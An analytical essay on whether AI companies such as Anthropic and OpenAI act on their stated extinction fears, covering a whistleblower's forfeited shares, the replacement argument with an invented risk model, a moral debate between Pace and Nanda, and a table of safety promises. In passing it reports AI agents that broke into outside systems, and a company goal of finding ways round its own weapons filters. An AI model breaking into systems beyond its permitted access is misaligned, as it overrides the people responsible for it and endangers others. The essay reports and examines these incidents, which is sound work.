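Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic and promised to donate the shares he had earned and kept from OpenAI, which is why some reports say he gave up his shares and others say he promised to donate them. Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before their stock vested, meaning that it became theirs to keep. Coxon told Axios that he left two months too early and received none (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

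On 9 November, at Stanford University, a professor asked him why he had not given up the OpenAI shares as well. "I like money, bro", he answered, and agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also saw no sign that donating the money would change anything. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later, after people on social media ridiculed him, he committed to giving the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

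The shares matter because they could be a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because it would be too expensive for a pretender. Suppose a person gains *b* in money or fame from being believed, and the act costs them *c*. A sincere person also values what the warning might achieve at *v*. A pretender will act only if *b* is greater than *c*, while a sincere person will act if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*, so we can tell the two apart when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *v*.

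Coxon's fame was worth something, so *b* was not zero. But a pretender could have waited two months, collected the Anthropic shares and then resigned with much the same speech. The main advantage of resigning in September was that a warning might get more attention before Anthropic's listing, which the company expected as early as mid-October. This seems a small gain compared with the shares, although he has not said what they would have been worth. The pledge of his OpenAI stock is a weaker signal, because he made it under public pressure and has not yet carried it out.

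Daniel Kokotajlo gave a clearer sign that he believed his warnings when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked him to sign a promise not to criticise it, and he refused even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone who cared only about money would have signed. He had no reason to expect that refusing would make him famous, and he lost nothing by the standards of his own beliefs, since he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He could not have known that OpenAI would later drop the condition.

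Signals like these are direct evidence only about the people who send them, not about colleagues who stay, and a sincere person can still be wrong about AI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion at the price of the share sale. That would be a large sacrifice of a different kind and would show generosity, but people with no fear of AI could make the same gift.

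### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks this argument is easy to settle, unlike many about AI. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

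For the first point, he cites the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents expressed fear of extinction and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If money decided what people said about extinction, LeCun would be an odd exception.

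This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that outsiders are just as concerned. The survey's median answer was 10% with no time limit, whereas Hubinger gave more than 10% for a single decade and Amodei has given between 10% and 25%. Alexander names several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic to raise the alarm, but former employees who weren't worried had no reason to say so publicly.

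Some of the outsiders are also less independent than they look. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the hacking by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such money depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public. That gives some safety groups an interest in the companies' success. This interest is more likely to tempt them to go easy on the companies than to campaign for a halt. Most of the academics in the survey presumably don't share it.

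The second point is the strongest. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. By 2017 he was an employee at OpenAI and was publicly worrying about an arms race between developers. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and others on the losing side of this dispute later left to found Anthropic. These arguments went on for years and were mostly unprofitable, so it is difficult to see them as preparation for a share sale in 2026.

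Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business, and gave $10 million to AI safety research the following year. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Altman is a harder case than Amodei. Ten months is not long, and he could already have been thinking about a company. In the same piece he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which is roughly what critics of regulatory capture accuse the companies of wanting now. Alexander also says that Altman lied constantly to Amodei, which makes Altman's word poor evidence of what he believes. An old warning also shows only what someone thought at the time, and they may since have become less afraid but kept the language because it was useful.

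The third point, that the plots would be foolish, is only partly right. The warnings have brought the companies trouble. Newport has suggested that Congress act against them, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, has called for a boycott of their consumer products. When export controls hit Anthropic's own models, LeCun remarked that its fear-mongering had finally paid off. Meta, which could easily afford the lawyers that regulation requires, has set up four political committees to fight state AI laws and plans to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. If frightening the public were an obviously good way to gain an advantage, we might expect Meta to try it.

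But companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans, and this one has not failed. Anthropic's warnings have helped to distinguish it from its rivals, and its share sale was the largest ever. The strategy could also be wise for Anthropic but foolish for Meta, because only Anthropic's reputation depends on safety. So the third point makes a secret plot less likely, but executives may still have noticed that a sincere belief was good for business and made the most of it.

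### How a sincere belief can serve the company

Anthropic benefits when customers think its models are powerful and recruits think its work is important, but everyone there may still be honest, just as a locksmith who profits from warning about burglars may be right.

A subtler problem is motivated reasoning, in which people judge arguments less critically when they want the conclusion to be true, usually without noticing. The Los Angeles Times columnist cites an estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options. An employee in that position who decided that the company should stop would also be accepting the loss of much of this money, and so might well demand stronger proof for stopping than for continuing.

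Money can't easily explain the fear of extinction, though. Shareholders have a financial incentive to believe that AI will be powerful, but also that their company can keep it safe, so their interests should make them less inclined to expect extinction. Financial bias is more likely to affect beliefs about their own role, such as Hubinger's belief that Anthropic is trying its best, or the common belief that a rival would do worse.

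Coxon described something like this after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. This is one employee's impression. If it is accurate, staff sincerely held exaggerated fears about their rivals, and those fears made it easier for them to keep doing what they already wanted to do.

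The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth reduces their financial motive, but the rest would still be worth about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion for each of the seven. People who intend to spend their shares on good causes also have an honourable reason to want a high share price, which could make the bias harder for them to recognise. Motives other than money can also bias them, since people like to think they are indispensable to humanity's survival and find it hard to conclude that their friends have spent years making things worse.

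People outside the companies can share these biases. *What just happened?* criticises a network of people in AI safety who accepted arguments from good consequences but were committed to "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". According to the essay, the wider community was also unwilling to criticise the companies until recently. People can stay silent in this way without lying, particularly when they expect to need the companies' cooperation later.

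People can also believe the danger is real without meaning what they say about the remedy. At Stanford, Coxon said that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep employees from leaving in large numbers. The companies do have reason to worry about this, because more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development. But Coxon was guessing at the executives' motives, and what the companies have given up for safety is better evidence of whether he is right.

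Coxon's doubts suggest that the case for staying is more than an excuse for keeping the money. Two months after giving up his Anthropic shares, he told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, that he might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and that he might go back.

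## Does believing AI could kill everyone commit a developer to stopping?

Whether a developer that believes AI might kill everyone should stop also depends on what would happen afterwards, and people who are equally afraid of AI disagree about that. Coxon feared AI but still doubted his decision to leave Anthropic. Critics who say the companies don't act on their beliefs assume that a company that thinks AI might kill everyone, and doesn't want that, should simply stop.

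### What conduct reveals

A woman who leaves home without an umbrella may think it won't rain. Or she may not mind getting wet, may not own an umbrella, or may know that hers is broken. An observer can't tell what she believes about the weather without knowing what she wants, what else she could have done and what she expected each choice to achieve.

Some people who build AI may not want humanity to survive. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. Someone with that view could believe AI might kill everyone and still build it as fast as possible. Others may care about people alive today but give no weight to future generations. Habryka, who rejects this view, thinks it would justify accepting a 50% chance of extinction if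 AI could lengthen the lives of people alive today by more than about 35 years.

A single company can decide whether to develop AI, but it cannot ensure that nobody builds dangerous AI. People disagree about what would happen if it stopped.

A developer therefore contradicts itself only if it wants humanity to survive, is free to stop, thinks its own work makes extinction more likely, and carries on anyway. Critics have plenty of evidence that people at Anthropic fear AI, including Hubinger's estimate, but much less that those people think Anthropic is increasing the risk. One employee who works on making its models more capable wrote on LessWrong that this work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but gave about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. Continuing the work despite that chance is alarming, but it is consistent with believing that the work reduces the risk on balance.

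Some outsiders draw the opposite conclusion from the same conduct. They argue that the executives, who have families and would die with everyone else, must have a plan they expect to work. This argument is no more reliable, because these outsiders also infer a belief from a choice without knowing what the executives think would happen if they stopped.

Lobbying, which Samin often complains about, is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want than the fact that the company keeps training models. A company that builds AI only because its rivals would do so anyway should welcome a law that stops everyone, since the law would remove its reason for building. If it fought such a law, critics would have much better grounds for thinking that its leaders wanted something else. But a company can want regulation and still think that a particular bill is badly written.

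### The replacement argument

The replacement argument has a weak form and a strong form, and people often switch between them. In the weak form, stopping would achieve nothing because others would build the same systems anyway. That might make a company feel less guilty, but it gives the company no positive reason to continue. In the strong form, continuing makes people safer, because a careful developer in the lead is less dangerous than a careless one and can also influence the others.

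A commenter under one of Samin's posts gave an example of the strong form. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic is first to build AI as capable as people, and 30% if another company is. That person might prefer a worldwide pause but doubt anyone can get one. They might also think Anthropic can do more good while it has some of the best models, since it can lobby with more authority, do safety research that requires such models, and adopt safeguards that its competitors would be embarrassed not to copy. The commenter didn't think most people at Anthropic reasoned this way, but believed some of the most influential did.

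Another commenter pointed out that the difference between 15% and 30% overstates the benefit, because Anthropic might not be first, and being first might not stop other companies from building dangerous systems later. The original commenter agreed, but thought the first company could still influence how people use the technology and what rules they make about it.

A different reply was that anyone who believes this argument should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop every developer in the world, including Anthropic. Krueger told the committee that the companies' reasons include "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and a desire to make a lot of money. He thinks their main mistake is assuming that nobody can stop everyone at once. Training the most capable models requires enormous numbers of chips and large data centres, so governments could slow the race by cutting off access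 to them.

People also disagree about how replaceable the leading developers have been. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander imagined a world in which nobody who cared about alignment had founded an AI company. Computing would still have become cheaper. Training a model equivalent to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, costs about $20 on modern chips, so he thinks somebody would eventually have trained one. The leading companies might then have been Meta and a Google without DeepMind, both of which had less interest in safety.

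This is a good argument that somebody would have built such models eventually, but weak evidence about when. Alexander noted that some of the fall in cost may come from progress that OpenAI encouraged. A commenter under Samin's posts gave the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems in steps. Many researchers had been experimenting with the idea, but the commenter thought that other companies put vast resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. The commenter also thought that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most capable AI might plausibly be delayed by five to ten years. Another commenter doubted that if Alec Radford had chosen not to lead the work on the first GPT model, someone else would have taken his place within a month. A delay of several years could matter a great deal if people used it to work on alignment or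 negotiate a treaty.

### An invented example

A small model shows which beliefs the replacement argument depends on. Let *q* be the chance that the company's own system turns out to be the decisive one, meaning the one that determines whether humanity survives. Then:

Risk if the company continues = *q*·*r*L + (1 − *q*)·(*r*O − *b*) + *a*

Risk if the company stops = *r*O − *s*

The table defines the other symbols and gives two sets of invented numbers. The letters *b*, *a* and *s* stand for percentage points of risk.

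| | Slight effect on the race | Large effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| *q*: chance that the company's system is decisive | 30% | 30% |
| *r*L: risk if its own system is decisive | 20% | 20% |
| *r*O: risk if a rival's system is decisive | 30% | 30% |
| *b*: reduction in risk from its influence on rivals | 2 | 2 |
| *a*: increase in risk from speeding up the race | 2 | 5 |
| *s*: reduction in risk from stopping as a signal | 0 | 3 |
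| **Risk if it continues** | **27.6%** | **30.6%** |
| **Risk if it stops** | **30%** | **27%** |

In the middle column, the company's own system contributes 30% of 20, or 6 points. Rivals' systems contribute 70% of 28, or 19.6 points. The figure is 28 rather than 30 because the company's influence has made those systems slightly safer. Speeding up the race adds 2 more points, for a total risk of 27.6%. If the company stops, the risk from its rivals is 30%, so continuing is safer.

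In the last column, the company is just as afraid of its own and its rivals' systems, but it thinks that its work speeds up the race more and that giving up such a profitable business would frighten others into acting. Continuing is now 3.6 points more dangerous than stopping.

Rearranging the formulas shows what decides the matter. Continuing is safer only if

*q*·(*r*O − *r*L) + (1 − *q*)·*b* > *a* + *s*

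With these numbers the left side is 3 + 1.4 = 4.4 points, so the company should continue if *a* and *s* add up to less than 4.4 and stop if they add up to more. Only the difference between the risk from its own system and the risk from its rivals' matters here, so the company would get the same answer if those risks were 2% and 12% or 70% and 80%. Racing would probably do more harm in a more dangerous world, so the other numbers might change too. Still, nobody can tell from a developer's p(doom) alone whether it ought to stop.

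The model also fits MIRI's view that a careful developer in the lead wouldn't help. *r*L and *r*O might then both be 95%, which makes the first term zero. With *b* and *a* at 2 points and *s* at 0, the risk is 95.6% if the developer continues and 95% if it stops.

The model ignores timing, although a catastrophe that came five years later would give everyone five more years. It also doesn't distinguish between a company that builds quietly and one that builds while urging governments to stop everyone. And *r*L has to include any danger that rivals still pose after the company has won, which a company confident in its own carefulness could easily forget.

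### Risking people's lives without asking them

Some critics think a model like this misses the point even if the numbers are right. Under Samin's posts, one commenter challenged opponents of Anthropic to produce a model with numbers or admit that they were confused. Another replied that some ethical considerations are hard to quantify, and that people should consider how others would react on learning what they had done. This commenter wrote that the public might well riot all over the world if it learned that companies were creating minds with a double-digit percentage chance of killing everyone. The commenter added that most people would not be reassured to hear that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small, and would think "it's not okay to risk extinction, period."

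The first commenter asked whether there had been worldwide riots against the creators of nuclear weapons. Someone replied that the public only learned about the close calls much later, and that a country has a reason to want nuclear weapons if its enemy has them. The objection does not depend on whether people would riot. People may stay quiet about a danger because they feel helpless or don't believe in it, and it can still be wrong to impose it on them.

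Banning people from imposing any risk on others without their consent would be absurd, because anyone who drives a car slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Societies accept this because the risk is small, the law limits it, and most people benefit from being allowed to drive. A 20% chance that everyone dies is far greater than any risk of this kind.

If the company stops and its rivals go on, people face a 30% risk instead of 27.6%, and they never consented to that either. A critic who says the company must still stop has to think that endangering people is morally different from failing to protect them from somebody else. Many people do think so, and some of them favour a rule against building such systems, whatever the results.

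### Murder, surgery and war

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, defended such a rule in a long exchange with Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under Samin's posts. Nanda argued that some plan like Anthropic's, in which a company becomes important and uses its influence to improve norms and regulation, could be right, though he did not defend everything Anthropic had done.

Pace began with an assassin who is going to kill two people but offers to spare one of them if you kill the other. If you accepted, a court would still convict you of murder, even though you had saved a life. Pace thinks that results matter in the end, but that people are bad at predicting them and so do better by following firm rules against murder, theft and building a doomsday machine. He gave the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who might regret some business deal after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange.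 The easiest way to avoid the disaster would have been not to steal his customers' deposits.

Nanda replied that if you don't murder someone, that person normally lives, whereas if Anthropic stops, another company may cause the catastrophe anyway. Pace answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still aren't allowed to try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

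Pace's example leaves out what Bob would want. Suppose the gang will certainly leave Bob alone if you shoot first, and you are a much worse shot than they are. Bob might then beg you to do it. If you killed him, it would still be horrible, but it would no longer be clear that you had wronged him. The most objectionable part of Pace's version seems to be that you decide this for Bob. AI developers also presumably hope that nobody will die, whereas a murderer intends the victim to die.

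Nanda preferred to compare the developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. Pace pointed out that a surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent. Doctors do operate on unconscious patients in an emergency, when they can assume that the patient would agree. But most people are able to say whether they accept the risk from AI, and governments could at least ask some of them.

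Nanda also used examples from war. He thought Allied soldiers were right to kill Nazi soldiers. He also argued that if building anything that might cause a catastrophe is always wrong, every nuclear power should disarm immediately. He does not want countries to disarm unilaterally, though he would like them to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to disarm together. Pace was unsure, but thought unilateral disarmament might be the ethical choice if nuclear winter really threatened human survival, and that a country should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

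The wartime examples show that moral rules can have exceptions, but the examples don't fit AI very well. Allied soldiers were fighting an army that was attacking people, whereas a dangerous AI would also kill people who had nothing to do with the race. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being used, but an AI company has commercial reasons to keep using and improving its product, which could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. Pace also warned about a general who says that war is inevitable and then never takes responsibility for starting one.

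Pace eventually described a case he would consider merely morally murky. A company might be allowed to build such a system if it loudly told everyone that it was building a potential doomsday machine and that they should shut down its whole industry, and if it seriously lobbied and advertised for that shutdown. Another commenter, Ryan, explained that this would be something like asking for consent. Nanda found that position much more reasonable than what he had taken Pace to mean, though he doubted that governments reliably express what informed citizens want.

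Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown partly meets Pace's condition, but he asked for slower development, whereas Pace wanted companies to demand that governments shut them down. Even a company that did everything Pace asked could not treat silence as consent, just as a surgeon cannot when a patient hears the risks and doesn't answer. The American government also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries, such as Kenya.

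The rule may not apply to a developer who doesn't share the critic's fears. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a LessWrong post, argues that a person breaks such a rule only if they themselves believe that the company they support has a fairly high chance of causing great harm. A critic who thinks a developer has underestimated the danger should say so, rather than accuse the developer of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critic's beliefs.

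This seems right about blame, but it would mean that Hubinger and Amodei are breaking the rule, because they have said publicly that the danger is substantial, while a rival who did the same work and dismissed the danger would not be. Companies could then comply with the rule by persuading themselves that their work was safe. The law often avoids this problem by holding manufacturers liable for harmful products even if they followed every safety procedure. Companies may have a similar moral duty to find out how dangerous a product is before building it.

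### What if every developer reasons this way?

A common test of a moral principle is to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it, and the replacement argument does badly on this test. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted one to OpenAI. Both groups could claim they would be more careful than the people already in the race, but both made the race more crowded. Pace compared this to founding a third political party, with the same sort of supporters but wiser leaders, in a country where two parties already want to commit genocide. Nanda said he would not object to the third party if it made genocide less likely.

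In his blog essay *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander tries to work out what such a test requires. The test explains why nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a very bad one. Far more people think they can foresee the good effects of an assassination than actually can, so a country is stable only if they all refuse, including the few who would have been right. But the same test seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army. If every country did this, there would be no more war, though it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do it alone.

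Alexander therefore adds an exception to the rule that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it. They can break the rule if others already break it so badly that following it would let an enemy take advantage of them. This allows Ukraine to keep its army, but it doesn't allow Alexander to spread useful falsehoods on his blog just because other bloggers do, since he isn't bound to lose to them by staying honest. He thinks the exception also permits supporting the most careful AI company, because many companies are already racing and nobody is holding back in return for others doing the same.

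Alexander admits that his exception would also allow someone to become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. He doesn't find a rule that forbids this and still allows Ukraine to defend itself.

Ukraine's army protects people from an attacker, while the guard takes part in the harm and only does a little less of it. This difference may help in judging AI developers. A developer resembles Ukraine if its system could protect people from a rival's dangerous system, or if its influence makes rivals safer. It looks more like the guard if it only replaces a 30% risk with a 20% risk of its own making. Companies that use the replacement argument should therefore be able to explain how their system would protect anyone.

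The invented model shows another weakness. Suppose two companies each put the risk from their own system at 20% and from the other's at 30%. They can't both be right. An outsider who didn't know which was more careful might put both at 25%. With the other numbers from the middle column, the risk would then be 25.6% if a company continued and 25% if it stopped. The outsider would therefore tell either company to stop, even though each has calculated that it should continue. Each company also takes its rival's work as given, so neither counts how much safer everyone would be if both stopped.

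### Who makes the estimates?

The result often depends on differences of two or three points, which nobody knows how to measure. A machine-learning specialist who had given up work on AI capabilities about ten years earlier commented on Samin's posts that it was really hard to estimate how much difference that decision had made. In that work, the specialist might have had good ideas but carried them out badly, or might have sped OpenAI up by 2% just by asking people good questions over lunch.

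When the evidence is this poor, self-interest can easily bias a company's estimates. A company that wants to continue has a motive to believe that it is hardly speeding up the race, that rivals are learning from its good example, and that few would pay much attention if it stopped. These beliefs make its estimates of *a* and *s* too low and its estimate of *b* too high, and all three errors favour continuing. In the middle column, if the true value of *a* were 4.5 and the company believed it was 2, the company would continue when it should stop. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" towards rivals suggests that companies may exaggerate *r*O as well.

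Executives have a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately, since they would die too. On LessWrong, one commenter compared them to a king who takes the same new vaccine as his subjects. Pace replied that the king taking it protects his subjects well enough if the vaccine kills within a week, but less well if it kills ten years later and the king can make an excellent deal by accepting it and would rather not think about the side effects. He argued that higher stakes usually increase the pressure to rationalise. A developer can focus on having a better chance than its rivals and avoid asking whether any of them has a good chance.

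Opponents of the companies can be biased too. Pace expects that if Anthropic shut down for fear of causing extinction, it would have "massive positive effects", because the staff of other companies and their friends would become more frightened. Someone who has spent years urging companies to stop may easily overestimate *s*. But campaigners don't usually make billions from this mistake, and they aren't building the system.

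Nanda's exception applies only to people who still expect to reduce the risk after allowing for their own biases and overconfidence. A company can't easily establish this by consulting its own staff. It could publish its estimates and ask people who own no shares in it to make their own. Pace wants the executives to debate critics such as Hinton and Bengio in public. Before it has a finished model to sell, a company can also decide which test results would make it stop, and publish that decision so that outsiders will notice if the company later changes it.

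## What did the companies promise, and what did they do?

In September 2023, Anthropic published conditions under which it would pause training. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. OpenAI has also made promises that would have been expensive to keep. The table lists both companies' main promises in date order, and some acts of restraint that they had not promised beforehand.

| Date | Promise or act | What happened next | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check? |
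|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to human-level AI first | It still competes with all its rivals | None so far | Barely, since OpenAI decides which rivals qualify |
| 2022–23 | Anthropic will not push the frontier (disputed) | It released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that it beat GPT-4 | None | Launches are public, but the alleged assurances were private |
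| July 2023 | OpenAI will give a fifth of its computing power to superalignment | It dissolved the team in May 2024 | Unknown, but probably far below a fifth | No |
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | It delayed one release by about a week in 2025 and dropped the promise in February 2026 | Small | The wording, yes, but hardly the tests |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release | It released models of this class in June, with stronger safeguards | Part of a lead of several months | Mostly |
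| July–September 2026 | Both companies pause some training after their agents broke into outside systems | OpenAI paused again and shelved a release, and Anthropic improved its monitoring | Weeks of training and, for OpenAI, a planned product | Partly |
| September 2026 | Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company | It has begun to do so | Staff time and some secrecy | Yes, apart from what Anthropic redacts |
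| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | The delay lasts until January or later | Disputed | Not from outside |
| November 2026 | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | It has only just begun | Small so far | Not yet |

### OpenAI's early promises

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

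Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and its models are among the best. But OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't ahead, isn't close enough to AGI or isn't careful enough, and the promise leaves all three judgements to OpenAI. Critics therefore can't show that OpenAI has broken the promise, though they can fairly say that a company could keep it for ever without doing anything.

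OpenAI made a much more definite promise in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his staff had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

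OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much the team used. The evidence against it comes from former insiders, some of whom had quarrelled with the company. Still, Leike had led the team, and his complaint fits what the others said.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind its rivals?

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once other companies' public models had nearly caught up. The document also argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. It described what Anthropic had done but made no promise about later models.

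The dispute began a year later, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it outperformed GPT-4. Gwern Branwen, an essayist well known among rationalists, said he had come away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had a similar impression.

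Several people independently remember the same assurance, so Amodei probably gave them that impression. The assurance was not a public commitment, and an outsider can't tell whether he was describing a firm policy or a current preference. That difference matters less to anyone who invested in Anthropic or went to work there because of what they had heard.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was public and fairly precise. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains, relaying a Bloomberg report, an ASL-2 model can give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use them. Anthropic committed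 to stronger safeguards at each level, and to pausing the training of more powerful models if those safeguards weren't ready.

The policy had some effect. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people build biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release their own models. According to Infobae, he postponed the launch anyway, and after nearly a week of tests the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Amodei called the delay painful. Anthropic might well refuse to delay a model for a year if one week was painful, but nobody outside the company was demanding those tests, so it seems to have taken its own rules seriously.

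In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Shortly before that, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by Anthropic's own staff, which made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development over catastrophic risks only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It used a form of the replacement argument, saying that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace. It also argued that existing tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company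 could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but it removed that promise for cases where rivals don't pause, which is mainly when it would matter. Its reasons were hardly new, since companies were already racing in 2023. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor, and from 2024 the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people remember. But people had relied on it when they took jobs at Anthropic or held the company up as a model for regulators, and most of them had presumably not read the exceptions.

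Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. That makes deceit less likely, but it also means that nobody knows whether Anthropic would have paused. CBS News reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The 2023 policy called for a pause in that situation.

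In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals. It has met at least one of these goals early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In February it set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. The deadline was January 2027, and on 6 October 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the goal with an automated system. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It can also change its own risk thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, announced new ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

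### What did Anthropic ask of lawmakers?

Anthropic's record on laws that would bind every developer is mixed, though better than OpenAI's.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, for example by removing a proposed new agency and the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, its CEO, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Elon Musk, who also owned an AI company, had supported it outright, so a developer could have done more than Anthropic did.

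In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It took no official position on New York's RAISE Act that June, but Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines might threaten smaller companies. In December the governor signed a version closer to California's law, and Anthropic welcomed it.

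The most damaging episode came in October 2026, when the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on a critical technology blog, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injury. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these rules included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

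Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints with objections. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted because Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly, as they can over chemical hazards at work. Mowshowitz answered that chemical accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He noted that the attack by OpenAI's agents, which killed nobody, would have fallen far below the draft's thresholds. Cimino has the stronger case on one point, because the draft would have made companies report any model that breaks out and gains access to outside systems, a requirement that seems to cover that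 attack. The draft would also have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement.

The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic opposes strong regulation. Lobbyists often propose what they think can pass, and Cimino said that some members of Congress wouldn't back a bill that left the states free to regulate. But Anthropic was offering concessions to opponents whose political position was already weakening. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its political campaign.

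Six weeks later Amodei called for a tougher law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been a compromise and the essay a statement of his aim. He didn't publish a bill, so it's hard to say which version Anthropic's lobbyists will work for.

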